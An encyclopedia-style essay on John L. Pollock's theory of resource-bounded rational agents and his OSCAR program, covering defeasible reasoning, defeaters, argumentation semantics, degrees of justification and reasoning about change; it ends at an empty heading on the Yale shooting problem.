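# John L. Pollock on building rational agents with bounded resources

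## Who Pollock was and why he tried to build a person

John L. Pollock (1940–2009) was an American philosopher who worked on knowledge, reasoning, probability and rational choice. Later in his career he also wrote OSCAR, a computer program in LISP, and he wanted it to run his entire theory of rational thought. The theory concerns what he called resource-bounded agents, meaning thinkers with limited time, memory and computing power. These include people and any machine that anyone could build.

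Pollock earned a degree in physics, philosophy and mathematics at the University of Minnesota and a doctorate at Berkeley in 1965, according to the St. Louis Park Historical Society's *John L. Pollock*. He moved to the University of Arizona in 1978 and, according to his *Obituary*, held a chair there in both philosophy and cognitive science.

Pollock began as an epistemologist. In *Knowledge and Justification* (1974), he asked what entitles people to their beliefs. His answer relied on defeasible reasons, which support a conclusion but can lose their force when the thinker learns more. Pollock (1989) carried this work into AI in *How to Build a Person*, where he defended the view that people are intelligent machines and closed with a sketch of how to make one. *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) developed the sketch into a detailed theory backed by a program. A 1996 review in the *Review of Metaphysics*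 noted that this committed him to the view that rational agents must follow rules a programmer can state as algorithms. *Thinking about Acting* (2006) dealt with decisions. In *Publications* (2013), an annotated list on his website, Pollock described the book's question as what to do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations", as opposed to what an ideal agent would do.

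### A theory that has to run

Pollock programmed because he believed that a theory of rationality is wrong if nobody could build an agent that works as it describes. In a passage from the preface to *Cognitive Carpentry* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the implementability of such a theory is "a necessary condition for its correctness".

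Pollock gave the argument behind this in *Rational Cognition*, an unpublished book draft. People know how to reason in roughly the way they know how to ride a bicycle. They can do it, and can often feel when they are doing it badly, but they can't write out the rules. A theory of rationality tries to write them out, as linguists do for grammar, using speakers' judgments that a sentence sounds wrong as data. A rule that no thinker could follow cannot be part of what people know how to do, so it is not a rule of human rationality. This rules out two familiar proposals, that a rational agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs and that it surveys all possible actions and picks the one with the highest expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). No real agent can survey all possible actions, because there are always infinitely many.

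Pollock also used programming to find mistakes in theories that pass this first test. Philosophers usually test a rule by imagining a case, and sometimes that is enough. Most epistemologists once accepted the Nicod principle, on which each observed A that is also a B supports the generalization "all As are Bs". In 1955 Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was first examined before the year 2000, or if it is blue and was not. Every green emerald examined before 2000 was therefore also grue. The Nicod principle needed repair because it let the same emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which together entail that nobody will examine a new emerald after 2000.

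But grue is a simple example, and it took a clever person to think of it. Pollock argued on the OSCAR project's website that people can work through only fairly simple examples from the armchair, and often misjudge even those. A program applies the theory mechanically to examples too complicated to follow by hand, and this turns up counterexamples that nobody would have imagined. He concluded that "Philosophy needs AI", and thought it equally true that AI needs philosophy.

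The test is strongest against theories meant as instructions for real agents. Someone who defends expected utility as a standard for scoring decisions, rather than a procedure for making them, can accept Pollock's point and keep the theory, and Pollock himself allowed that theories of this sort have some value. A successful run is also weaker evidence than a failed one, because someone still has to judge whether OSCAR's conclusions are reasonable, and that judgment draws on the same intuitions as the armchair method. Pollock's own work was subject to the same test, and one of his late overviews of OSCAR describes the part of the program that weighs plans by value and probability as still in progress.

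Pollock also didn't require the program to copy people in every detail. Psychologists report that people find it natural to reason from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", but at first unnatural to reason from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". He saw no harm in building the second pattern into a machine.

### Believing, doing and knowing very little

Pollock's theory divides rational thought into epistemic cognition, which is thinking about what to believe, and practical cognition, which is thinking about what to do. Practical cognition includes valuing outcomes, setting goals, and adopting and carrying out plans. Pollock thought many AI researchers were wrong to assume that a single process handles both kinds of thinking and only its subject changes.

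Forming a belief cannot be just one more action to choose, because choosing well requires facts about the situation, and an agent gets those facts by forming beliefs. Each belief would need earlier beliefs to guide the choice of it, and the regress would never end. Reducing deciding to forming beliefs works better, since much of deciding consists in working out what one should do. Yet a person can conclude that he should get up and still lie in bed, so something besides the belief has to produce the action.

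The two kinds of thinking also treat ties differently. If Jones says that it is raining and Smith, whom you trust just as much, says that it isn't, you should suspend judgment. But failing to choose between tied actions can be fatal, so a sensible agent picks one at random. Buridan's ass, in the medieval story, starved between two equally good bales of hay because it had no reason to prefer either. Pollock did not think the two kinds of thinking were sharply separate. In his design, the machinery of epistemic cognition carries out most of the agent's thinking, including constructing plans.

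Both kinds of thinking start from what Pollock called pervasive ignorance. The world is too complicated for any agent to know more than a small fraction of what is true, and Pollock described the whole architecture of OSCAR as growing from this idea. Designers of AI planning programs had usually avoided the problem by giving the program everything relevant to its task at the outset. They often relied on the closed world assumption, under which anything missing from the program's list of facts counts as false. This works for a warehouse with a complete inventory, but not for someone who wants to adopt a kitten. She has no list of all the kittens there are, and one she hasn't heard of may still exist, yet she can form a good plan to visit the shelter and bring one home. Pollock's solution was an agent that draws conclusions from partial information and retracts them when it has to.

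### From a rational agent to a person

Pollock wanted to build more than a good reasoner. In the preface of *How to Build a Person*, quoted in a review by Banaji (1992), he said he would defend three theses. Token physicalism is the view that every mental event is a physical event. Agent materialism is the view that persons are physical objects. Strong AI is the view that the right program running in the right physical system produces something that literally thinks and feels. The reviewer for The Spectator (1990) concluded bluntly that anyone who hopes to build a person must believe that people are machines.

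The book makes part of its case through a fable. Oscar is a machine that moves around the world using sensors, some of which detect damage to his body. His builders then add sensors that detect the states of the first ones. This is useful engineering because a creature that can notice its own pains can learn when they tend to occur and avoid them. Pollock (2005) gave the same reason for human introspection in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, a paper that appeared in 2008 as "What Am I?". Oscar now has information about the world and, separately, information about his own inner states. The second kind includes nothing about circuits. He can therefore wonder how the two kinds are related, which is the mind-body problem, even though his builders gave him only hardware and a program.

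The fable makes it plausible that a machine could be puzzled in the way philosophers are, but a sceptic could accept the whole story and still deny that Oscar's damage sensors cause it pain. To answer the sceptic, Pollock needed an account of what mental states are. He chose a version of functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. Similarly, carburetors come in many shapes and materials, and a device is a carburetor because of how it works.

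Carburetors also break, however, and a broken one is still a carburetor. Pollock therefore did not require a thing to behave as its functional description says on every occasion. On his definition a functional description is correct of a thing if there is a type of physical structure S and a type of circumstance C such that:

- the thing has a stable structure of type S;
- it tends to be in circumstances of type C;
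- by the laws of nature, anything with that structure in those circumstances will behave as described, for as long as it keeps the structure and stays in the circumstances.

The third condition turns out to matter a good deal.

"What Am I?" applies this to persons through an analogy with a word processor. Starting the program brings into existence something that opens windows and edits text, which computer scientists call a virtual machine. It is distinct from the computer, because two copies can run on one computer at the same time, and because quitting the program ends the word processor but not the computer. Philosophers have used arguments of the same form to show that a person is not a body, and some have concluded that persons must be non-physical, though nobody concludes that about word processors.

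Pollock concluded instead that the word processor is a "supervenient object". His standard example is a clay statue. Squashing the statue destroys it but leaves the lump of clay, while hollowing it out leaves the statue but not the original lump. The two can survive different changes, but at any given moment they are the same matter in the same place, and the clay's properties determine the statue's. A virtual machine is related to the computer that runs it in the same way.

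Pollock then made an empirical guess that thoughts and pains are to the nervous system what files and windows are to a computer. On this view, they are data structures in a virtual machine that the body runs. Analyzing the word "pain" could not establish this. He compared his proposal to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge, which people accepted because it explained what they had observed.

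Pollock rejected the view that a person is that virtual machine. A virtual machine is defined by its table of transitions from state to state, so any change to the table yields a different machine. A stroke can make someone lose only the common nouns for vegetables. This changes the table, but no one thinks it creates a new person. So the person supervenes on the virtual machine and can pass from one machine to another, as the statue can come to be made of different clay. People keep track of themselves through these changes by memory. They take themselves to be the ones who did something because they remember doing it.

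Pollock held that for a person to exist, a body must run a virtual machine that carries out cognition, and he thought this was probably sufficient too. The body does not need neurons. On this view, if a computer ran the right sort of program, there would be a person there, though not a human one.

### The nation of China

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block published the best-known objection to functionalism about minds. He imagined the government of China organizing its citizens to pass signals to one another, for a short while, in the pattern of a human brain. The nation as a whole would then have the brain's functional organization, but Block found it absurd to say that it would have thoughts and pains. If it wouldn't, functional organization is not enough for a mind.

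Pollock agreed that the nation would have no mental states, but he denied that it would have the organization. His third condition requires a physical structure that guarantees the behaviour by natural law, and citizens are free agents who might stop following instructions at any moment. If someone did assemble human beings into a structure that had to behave correctly, he said, it would no longer be obvious that there was no person there.

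Pollock's reply is only partly convincing. It relies on a contrast between free citizens and law-governed parts, but on his own view citizens are physical systems too, so he needs to explain why their cooperation couldn't also be governed by laws in suitable circumstances. More importantly, the reply addresses the worry that a citizen might wander off, while Block's example gets its force from the sense that this kind of signalling, however dependable, leaves out feeling. Pollock gave no argument against that intuition and only refused to share it in the version where the signalling is dependable. A reader who finds that version as absurd as the original has no reason yet to think that Oscar feels anything.

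### Whether "I" refers to anything

In *So You Think You Exist?* (2006), Jenann Ismael and Pollock, colleagues at Arizona, asked why a robot would need a word for itself at all. The question grew out of Pollock's own engineering.

A chess program can plan with beliefs about the board and the game, so it doesn't need a symbol for itself. A robot in an unpredictable world does, because its goals concern its own future and it has to learn what it can do. Its designer could refer to it by a description, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", only if the description were certain to fit in every situation the robot might meet, and no description is. Even a complete description wouldn't be enough. In an example adapted from John Perry, an amnesiac in the Stanford library reads a full biography of himself and feels sorry for the man in it, without ever thinking "that's me". The robot therefore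 needs a symbol that works like "I" and that its perception, goals and actions can all share.

But the symbol does this job whether or not it refers to anything. The robot's builders supply plastic, silicon, titanium and a program, but not a self. Yet the rules that make the robot's reasoning work will lead it to conclude that it exists and that it is not identical with its body. It can even run Descartes's argument, "I think, therefore I am". From outside, it looks mistaken. If it is, it is unclear why people, who reason in the same way for the same reasons, would be any better placed. The authors named the view that there are no selves "nolipsism". They did not adopt it, because they thought a person's own rules of reasoning make it impossible to give up the belief that he exists. They ended by admitting that "we really don't know what to conclude".

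In "What Am I?", Pollock cited the joint paper and said that he was now trying to resolve the puzzle it had left. He also traced his view that persons are supervenient objects back to his books of 1974 and 1989, and presented the virtual machine as an addition to that view. He had not changed his mind late, and "What Am I?" was not a retraction, though the publication dates might suggest either.

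His answer does deal with the central argument. Nobody installs a self in the robot, but the windows on a computer exist even though nobody installs them apart from running a program. The self he defends is still somewhat thin. By Pollock's account, supervenient objects exist because of how people group things over time, and he said outright that he was describing how we think about the world, not doing metaphysics. He also accepted that "I" is a vague term, so in advanced dementia there may be no fact about whether the same person is still present. A nolipsist could reply that nobody thought this kind of self was at stake, though Pollock would have said that it is as real as a statue or a brick house.

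Neither paper discusses what people might owe to such a machine or what dangers it might pose. Pollock came closest in a short passage of *Rational Cognition*, where he observed that agents who live together face coordination problems, that moral constraints are presumably a solution, and that how to build morality into an agent so that it affects what the agent does is "a very interesting question". The article *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* prefers his model to older ones built on beliefs, desires and intentions, but criticizes it as solipsistic and egoistic because OSCAR reasons alone and for its own ends.

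## How OSCAR decides what to believe when its reasons conflict

An agent that reasons from partial information will draw some conclusions that conflict. OSCAR therefore builds arguments first, then decides which to accept. Pollock had a formal version of this idea by 1979 but left it unpublished for years because, as he recalled in *Defeasible Reasoning*, "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested".

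### Two ways to defeat a reason

If an object looks red to you, you have a defeasible reason to believe it is red. If a colleague you trust then tells you it isn't, her testimony is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false.

Suppose instead that you notice red lamps shining on the object. White things and red things both look red under red light, so the object's looking red is now a poor guide to its colour, but the lamps give you no reason to think it is some other colour. This is an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion and which leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

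Pollock drew this distinction in 1970 and argued that there are no other kinds of defeater. According to Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, AI researchers independently came upon something like undercutting, soon dropped it to keep their formal theories simple, and returned to it because Pollock insisted on it.

### Four rules, and the loop that breaks them

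OSCAR records its reasoning in an inference graph, a network of conclusions connected by support and defeat links. Suppose you have seen many white swans and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony, so you should again believe that all swans are white.

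Four rules deliver this result. Pollock, in *OSCAR*, an overview of the program, stated them roughly as follows:

1. A conclusion is undefeated exactly when it is a starting point or has at least one undefeated argument for it.
2. An argument is undefeated exactly when every step in it is undefeated.
3. An argument is defeated if some undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its steps.
4. An argument is undefeated if no undefeated argument supports such a defeater.

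Nothing attacks the argument from Simon's remark, so it is undefeated. Herbert's argument is therefore defeated, and the argument from the white swans is undefeated.

Sometimes the rules have no argument to start from. For example, Jones and Smith disagree about the rain, which gives you two arguments that attack each other. Suspending judgment means treating both as defeated. But then neither has an undefeated attacker, so the fourth rule makes both undefeated. Pollock called this kind of standoff collective defeat.

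In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) argued against some AI researchers' view that an agent in this position should pick a side, since doing something is often better than doing nothing. His example was a doctor whose evidence is tied between two diseases. Picking a diagnosis at random could lead the doctor to treat the wrong disease and make the patient much worse. An agent that records its ignorance can still choose at random when little depends on the choice, as between two picnic sites, but if it turns the tie into a belief, it can no longer tell such cases from the medical one.

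### The lottery and the newspaper

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 is a larger standoff. A fair lottery has a million tickets, and one will win. Ticket 7 has a one in a million chance of winning, which is an excellent defeasible reason to believe it will lose. The same reason applies to every other ticket, but the tickets cannot all lose.

Pollock reasons that if the other 999,999 tickets lose and some ticket must win, ticket 7 wins. The reasons for thinking that the others will lose therefore combine into a rebutting defeater for "ticket 7 will lose". The same argument applies to every ticket, and there is no reason to favour one over another, so all million conclusions are collectively defeated. The agent may believe that each ticket is very unlikely to win, but not that it will lose.

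Kyburg thought it reasonable to believe of each ticket in a lottery that it will lose. Pollock replied that you should buy a one-dollar ticket if the prize is a billion dollars, but that buying it would be irrational if you were justified in believing it will lose. This argument seems to rule out other beliefs that Pollock considered justified. He thought people are justified in believing a newspaper's description of a lottery, yet nobody should bet a house against a penny that the description is correct.

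He needed that belief for a harder version of the puzzle, which he called "the lottery paradox paradox". People usually learn about a lottery from something like a newspaper, so their belief in its description is defeasible. From the description they can argue, ticket by ticket, that each one will lose. Together, these conclusions imply that no ticket will win, and so that the description they rely on is false. If this conflict were an ordinary standoff, readers would have to suspend judgment about any large lottery they read about.

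This puzzle led Pollock to the rule he published in 1994 and 1995. The rule uses maximal assignments, which label the graph in accordance with the four principles until no further label can be added consistently. Parts of the graph may remain unlabelled. An argument counts as undefeated only if it is undefeated in every maximal assignment.

The rain case has two assignments, one favouring Jones and one favouring Smith, so neither argument is undefeated in both. The lottery has a million assignments. In each, a different conclusion of the form "ticket i will lose" is defeated and the rest are undefeated, so none is undefeated in all of them. The newspaper version has the same million assignments. The argument against the report needs every ticket to lose, but a different one of those conclusions is defeated in each assignment, so the argument always fails and the report is always undefeated.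 OSCAR therefore accepts the newspaper's description of the lottery and suspends judgment about each ticket.

The rule is more cautious than it first appears because it applies to whole arguments. Suppose one witness says a suspect was in Paris, and an equally good witness says he was in Lyon at the same time. Each assignment supports "he was in France", but by a different argument, and neither argument survives in both assignments, so Pollock's rule withholds the conclusion. This seems right if the disagreement casts doubt on both witnesses, but too strict if they could easily have confused the two cities.

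### Why Pollock kept changing the rule

In this field, a semantics is a rule for deciding which arguments survive. Since 1995, the usual reference point has been the work of Phan Minh Dung, who studied only which arguments defeat which others, regardless of their content.

Pollock's first published version, from 1987, works in rounds. Every argument that does not defeat itself is "in" at round 0. At each later round, an argument is in unless one that was in at the previous round defeats it. The agent accepts an argument if it stays in from some round onward. The Jones and Smith arguments are both in at round 0, out at round 1, in again at round 2, and so on forever, so the agent accepts neither.

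Prakken and Horty explain that when no argument defeats itself, this matches what Dung called the grounded semantics. It first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then adds any whose attackers are all defeated by arguments already accepted, and repeats this until there are no more to add.

Self-defeating arguments caused problems for the 1987 rule. Suppose a witness named John says that he is not a credible witness. Believing him gives you a reason not to believe him. The 1987 rule discards the argument at the point where it undercuts itself, so it can't defeat any other argument. If John also says that the suspect hit the victim, you end up believing him about the suspect even though he has said he isn't credible. Under the 1994–95 rule, "John is not credible" can't consistently be labeled either defeated or undefeated. It gets no label, and neither does his claim about the suspect,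 so you believe neither. Hadassa Jakobovits later proved this version equivalent to Dung's preferred semantics, which considers every maximal set of arguments that can defend itself against attack.

Martin Caminada found in 2005 that leaving such arguments unlabelled can make the agent give up beliefs unrelated to them. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so any pair of arguments for "it rained" and "it did not rain" can be extended into an argument against any belief. Pollock thought this harmless because at least one of the pair would always be defeated. But suppose the two claims come from two witnesses who each also say that they themselves are not credible. Then neither claim gets a label, and neither does the argument built from the contradiction. An unlabelled argument can still block others, so this one could block any of the agent's other beliefs. The example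 is contrived, but the failure is serious for a rule meant to limit the damage from bad arguments.

Pollock's own last revision came from a different problem. Albert and Bob each say that the other is unreliable. Albert also says that the suspect hit the victim, and another man, Donald, says that he did not. In some maximal assignments of defeated and undefeated status, Albert is reliable and his testimony can defeat Donald's, so you believe neither of them about the suspect. The result changes when Carole is added, and Albert says that Bob is unreliable, Bob says that Carole is, and Carole says that Albert is. If Albert is right, Bob is unreliable, so nothing defeats Carole's claim that Albert is unreliable. No consistent assignment covers all three. Albert's testimony about the suspect can then never be undefeated, so it cannot defeat Donald's, and you believe Donald.

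It is hard to see why Donald should become believable just because his opponent's quarrel involves three people instead of two. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), Pollock admitted that the different handling of odd and even cycles "has always bothered" him, and he replaced the rule in *A Recursive Semantics for Defeasible Reasoning* (2009).

Trevor Bench-Capon defended the difference, in remarks that Prakken and Horty report, by calling even cycles dilemmas and odd cycles paradoxes. The two do differ logically, since there are two coherent accounts of whom to trust with two accusers and none with three. But this does not explain why Donald should benefit, because the absence of any coherent account of Albert's reliability is not evidence that Donald is right.

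### How strongly to believe

So far we have assumed that all arguments are equally strong. Pollock measured an argument's strength by its weakest link, which is its least justified premise or its weakest reason, whichever is weaker. He defended this rule with the example of an engineer who calculates the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements. If each measurement is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent. Engineers rely on such calculations anyway, so Pollock concluded that degrees of justification are not probabilities.

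The example is less decisive than Pollock thought, because engineers also allow for errors in measurement. His treatment of the lottery also depends heavily on the weakest-link rule. The probability that every ticket except number 7 will lose is one in a million, the same as the probability that number 7 will win. The argument that ticket 7 will win is as strong as the argument that it will lose only because, under the rule, combining 999,999 premises does not weaken an argument.

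The paradox of the preface is a harder case for the rule. An author has good reason to believe each claim in a long book, but a book that long almost certainly contains an error. If the rule applied here as it does in the lottery, it would defeat every claim. It would also defeat every judgment of colour, because even eyesight that is 99.9 percent reliable will almost certainly make at least one mistake in 10,000 judgments.

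Pollock distinguished the two cases by noting that if all the other tickets lose, the last one must win, whereas the truth of all the other claims in the book gives no such reason to think the last one is false. The author can therefore keep believing every claim. But Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, accept that whatever follows from warranted beliefs, the ones that would survive all possible reasoning, is itself warranted at least as strongly. An author whose claims are all warranted would then be warranted in believing that the book contains no errors, which is hard to accept.

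Pollock also held that when two arguments support the same conclusion, the conclusion gets only the strength of the better one. This looks wrong when two independent witnesses agree. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If both witnesses say yes, the chance that they are right is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or nearly 99 percent, but taking only the better argument leaves it at 90 percent.

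Pollock replied that the two reports together form a new argument, based on how often people are right when they agree. Agreement makes a claim more credible in a community where people speak independently, but less credible in one where they back each other up only when they are lying. No fixed formula for adding strengths could give both results.

This reply works well when the agent knows something about how the witnesses are connected, and it handles the 90 percent example correctly. It helps less when the two reasons are of different kinds, such as a faint memory and a stranger's remark, and the agent doesn't know how often two such reasons are both right. Most people would still become more confident. To do the same, Pollock's agent needs a way to estimate the joint probability, and Pollock later worked on one.

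His 2001 paper, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2002, also allowed weak counterarguments to reduce a conclusion's justification. Until then, a defeater weaker than its target had no effect. If one witness contradicted another who was only slightly more reliable, you could believe the better witness as firmly as if the other had never spoken. Under the new rule, if an argument has strength *x* and its counterargument has strength *y*, the conclusion's justification is *x* − *y*, or zero if *y* is at least as large as *x*.

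Pollock's main examples were biased lotteries. In one with ten tickets, ticket 1 has one chance in a million and each of the others has about one in nine. In another with 10,000 tickets, ticket 1 has the same chance and each of the others has about one in ten thousand. (Pollock's paper gives the others a smaller chance, but then the total would fall well short of one.) He felt that "ticket 1 will lose" is less well justified in the second lottery, because the counterargument is much stronger there. A reader who thinks in probabilities will object that ticket 1 is equally likely to lose in both. The pair of witnesses is a better example. Even if weak counterarguments do count, subtraction follows only if we also assume that strengthening both sides equally leaves the result unchanged.

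The new rule also gives some different answers when all the arguments are equally strong. In one example, Jones and Smith hear a weather forecast and disagree about whether it predicted rain. You then hear another forecast, which says it will stay dry. Under the 1995 rule, the unresolved claim that the first forecast predicted rain can still stop you from believing the second. Under the new rule, the disagreement leaves that claim with no justification, so it can't stop you. Pollock leaned towards the new answer, but found no consensus when he raised such cases at a workshop in Georgia.

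Pollock's new formula lets a rebutting and an undercutting defeater together defeat a conclusion that neither could defeat alone, which is in some tension with his refusal to let two supporting arguments add up. He welcomed this result because he had found examples that seemed to require it. But he never settled the theory of strengths, and in his late overview of the program he said he was not confident that OSCAR handled strengths correctly.

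### Default logic and belief revision

Ray Reiter's default logic of 1980 was the best-known alternative in AI. A default is a rule such as "if something is a bird, and nothing you know conflicts with its flying, infer that it flies". Pollock's defeasible reasons are more general. His agent learns that most birds fly and, instead of a special rule about birds, applies the statistical syllogism, which covers any subject. It lets the agent infer "this is a B" from "most As are Bs" and "this is an A".

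Pollock thought that some reasons have to be built in. An agent could not learn from experience that things that look red usually are red, because it would need to trust its eyes to collect the evidence. He also argued that default logic fails on self-defeating arguments like John's. In such cases it yields no acceptable set of conclusions, so an unrelated, good belief gets the same status as John's testimony.

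Pollock disagreed with the leading theory of belief revision about what a state of belief contains. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory, named after their initials, in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences, and gives axioms for how the set should change. One axiom requires the agent to believe any new information it takes in. Under another, if the information is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives nothing up. If it is inconsistent, the agent first removes as little as it can so that the remaining beliefs are consistent with the new information.

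Pollock and Gillies rejected nearly all of the AGM axioms. Someone who seems to see pink elephants but knows that he is hallucinating should not believe in the elephants. A defender of AGM could answer that the theory applies only to information the agent has already decided to accept, but the axiom about consistent information would still fail. If you believe that an object is red because it looks red, and then learn that red lamps are shining on it, you should give up the belief even though nothing you have learned contradicts it.

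An undercutting defeater targets the reason for a belief, and a set of beliefs contains no reasons. If two agents hold the same beliefs for different reasons, the same discovery should affect them differently. Pollock and Gillies therefore treated revision as adding an argument to the whole inference graph, rather than adding a sentence to a set of beliefs. This gives up the simplicity that made the AGM axioms attractive, but the lamp example is a good reason to do so.

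### What argumentation theory kept

Prakken and Horty call Pollock one of the founding fathers of computational argument. The clearest descendant of his work is ASPIC, a framework that Prakken and Sanjay Modgil developed from about 2010. Like OSCAR, it builds arguments from both deductive and defeasible rules and distinguishes rebutting from undercutting. It also allows attacks on an argument's premises, which Pollock had left out because he wanted to know what follows defeasibly from a consistent body of information.

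ASPIC can also formalize argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday argument such as the appeal to an expert. Each scheme comes with a list of critical questions. ASPIC treats the scheme as a defeasible reason in Pollock's sense, and a question like "is the expert biased?" as pointing to a possible defeater.

Researchers did not adopt all of Pollock's ideas. Prakken and Horty note that he assumed the strengths of any two reasons can be compared, and never considered arguments about which reason is stronger. They also list his work on reasoning with limited resources among the ideas that have not lasted.

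## Reasoning with too little time and too little knowledge

Pollock's rules for settling conflicts apply to whatever arguments an agent has built so far, and an agent never finishes building them. OSCAR reasons in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", because Pollock thought a weaker logic could not express ordinary science and mathematics. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can always tell whether a conclusion follows from given premises in this logic. A program that searches systematically will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may search forever if none does.

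Limited time is a worse problem for an agent that reasons defeasibly than for one that only proves theorems. Ideally the agent would rule out defeaters for a conclusion before relying on it, but that search may never end and the agent has to act. Pollock therefore had OSCAR build arguments without waiting to rule out defeaters, work out which conclusions are undefeated by the arguments it has so far, and act on those when it must. OSCAR reassesses which conclusions are undefeated as it finds more arguments.

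Pollock called such reasoning doubly defeasible. You may have to give up a conclusion because you learn something new or just because you think longer. Someone who agrees to meet a friend on Tuesday may realize an hour later that she has a dentist's appointment that day, though she has learned nothing in between. Most earlier theories dealt only with conclusions overturned by new information.

Double defeasibility also separates justified from warranted belief. A belief is justified if it is undefeated by the reasoning done so far, and warranted if it would stay undefeated after all possible reasoning from the same information. OSCAR can gain and lose justified beliefs as it reasons, whereas a theorem prover only adds conclusions. Pollock compared the set of justified beliefs to a wobbling soap bubble, which at any moment bulges past its final shape in some places and falls short of it in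 others. He showed that the status of each conclusion would eventually settle if the reasoning went on forever (logicians call a set that an agent can approach in this way Δ2). But the agent can't tell when a particular conclusion has settled, so it can't use this result to judge how far to trust a belief it has to act on today.

The definition of justification also seems to favor agents that never look for defeaters, since they keep all their beliefs. OSCAR avoids the crudest form of this problem by adding the search for defeaters to its list of things to think about whenever it draws a defeasible conclusion. How soon it does that search depends on how it manages the list.

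### What to think about next

OSCAR runs in an endless loop, taking the top item from a queue ordered by priority and processing it. An item can be a percept, a new conclusion or a question. Some questions come from practical cognition, as when an agent making travel plans needs to know when the train leaves, and others come from earlier questions. OSCAR reasons forward from percepts and conclusions and backward from questions, and checks whether each new conclusion answers an open question.

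Each rule of inference in OSCAR has a direction. OSCAR always infers P and Q separately from "P and Q", but it combines P and Q into "P and Q" only when it is trying to find out whether "P and Q" is true. If it combined them automatically, it would join everything it knows to everything else and never stop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* gives a small example. The premises are p → q ("if p, then q") and (q ∨ s) → r ("if q or s, then r"), and the question is whether p → r. The proof goes like this:

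1. OSCAR infers q → r from the second premise, because q alone is enough to make "q or s" true.
2. To establish p → r, it supposes p and looks for r.
3. From p and the first premise, it infers q.
4. From q and q → r, it infers r, which is what it was looking for.
5. It drops the supposition and concludes p → r.

Pollock compared this prover with OTTER, a leading program that used resolution, which means assuming that the desired conclusion is false and trying to derive a contradiction. Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a large library of test problems, chose 212 of them for both programs to attempt on the same hardware. OSCAR solved 16 problems that OTTER could not, and OTTER solved 3 that OSCAR could not. OSCAR was also 40 times faster on average, even though it was written in LISP, which is usually slower than OTTER's language, C. This is good evidence that reasoning from both ends is efficient,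 although a few problems on which OTTER was very slow could account for much of the average. The problems were all deductive, so the comparison did not test OSCAR's handling of defeaters.

Pollock found that OSCAR did deductive reasoning faster when it took simpler formulas first. He thought a complete agent should also consider how important a question is and how well supported a conclusion is, but he could not test this properly without a finished planner.

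People can also change the order themselves, as students do when they answer the easy exam questions first. Pollock called thinking about one's own thinking reflexive cognition, and he wanted OSCAR to be able to rearrange its queue in the same way. He also saw a danger, which is that a scholar who suspects a flaw in a cherished theory can avoid the problem by thinking about something else. Sometimes changing the subject is reasonable, for example if a tiger is stalking her. Pollock did not work out how to allow the reasonable cases without also allowing the evasion, and he left reflexive cognition out of the working program.

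### Quick and inflexible modules

Some tasks leave no time for explicit reasoning. A fielder can't work out the path of a ball from premises before it lands. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock assigned such tasks to "Q&I modules", short for "quick and inflexible". Each module does one kind of job rapidly, provided the environment meets certain conditions. He counted machine learning programs among them, as a fast substitute for generalizing from experience by explicit reasoning. That classification now looks too narrow, since learned models also carry out long chains of explicit reasoning.

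In OSCAR, a module's conclusions go on Pollock's task queue along with the conclusions the agent reaches by reasoning. Reasoning can therefore override a module, just as it overrides eyesight under red lamps. If the fielder notices that the ball is about to hit a wire, she has an undercutting defeater for her sense of where it will land. When the agent has no time to notice such things, it has to accept the module's answer.

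### Keeping track of a changing world

In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, Pollock defended direct realism, the view that the experience of seeming to see a red cup is itself a defeasible reason to believe that there is a red cup. Many philosophers have held instead that people first form beliefs about their own experiences, such as "I seem to see a red cup", and infer from these what the world is like. In *Vision, Knowledge, and the Mystery Link* (2005), Pollock and Iris Oved argued that colours do not look the same to all people at all times, and used computational theories of vision to explain how beliefs can still come directly from the visual image.

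But perception provides only glimpses. If you look at a clock tower and then at your watch to compare them, you have to assume that the clock's reading hasn't changed much while you looked away. Pollock called this inference temporal projection. If something was true earlier, that is a defeasible reason to believe it is still true. Pollock thought this rule has to be built in, like trust in one's eyes, because comparing observations made at different times already relies on it.

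Temporal projection is half of Pollock's answer to the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines the problem as the challenge of representing an action's effects in logic without also listing all the obvious things the action doesn't change. For example, painting a wall doesn't move the piano. With temporal projection, the agent doesn't need such a list, because it presumes that the piano stays where it is.

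The presumption weakens with time. OSCAR turns a probability *r* into a reason of strength 2*r* − 1, so a probability of 0.5 provides no reason at all. If an object's colour has a 0.999 chance of lasting through each time step, the reason to think it has the same colour after *t* steps has strength 2(0.999^*t*) − 1. In one of Pollock's test runs, an object named Fred looks red at step 1 and blue at step 30, and OSCAR has to work out its colour at step 50. Red would have to last 49 steps, so the reason for "red" has strength 0.904. Blue would have to last only 20, so the reason for "blue" has strength 0.960. OSCAR first answers "red", then switches to "blue" when the second percept arrives.

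The answer is right, but the margin should be larger. If Fred was blue at step 30, the fact that it was red at step 1 is no longer any reason to think it is red at step 50. OSCAR still treats it as a reason, only one slightly too weak to prevail. Under Pollock's later rule, which subtracts the strength of the counterargument, "blue" would have a justification of only 0.056 on these figures.

### The Yale shooting problem

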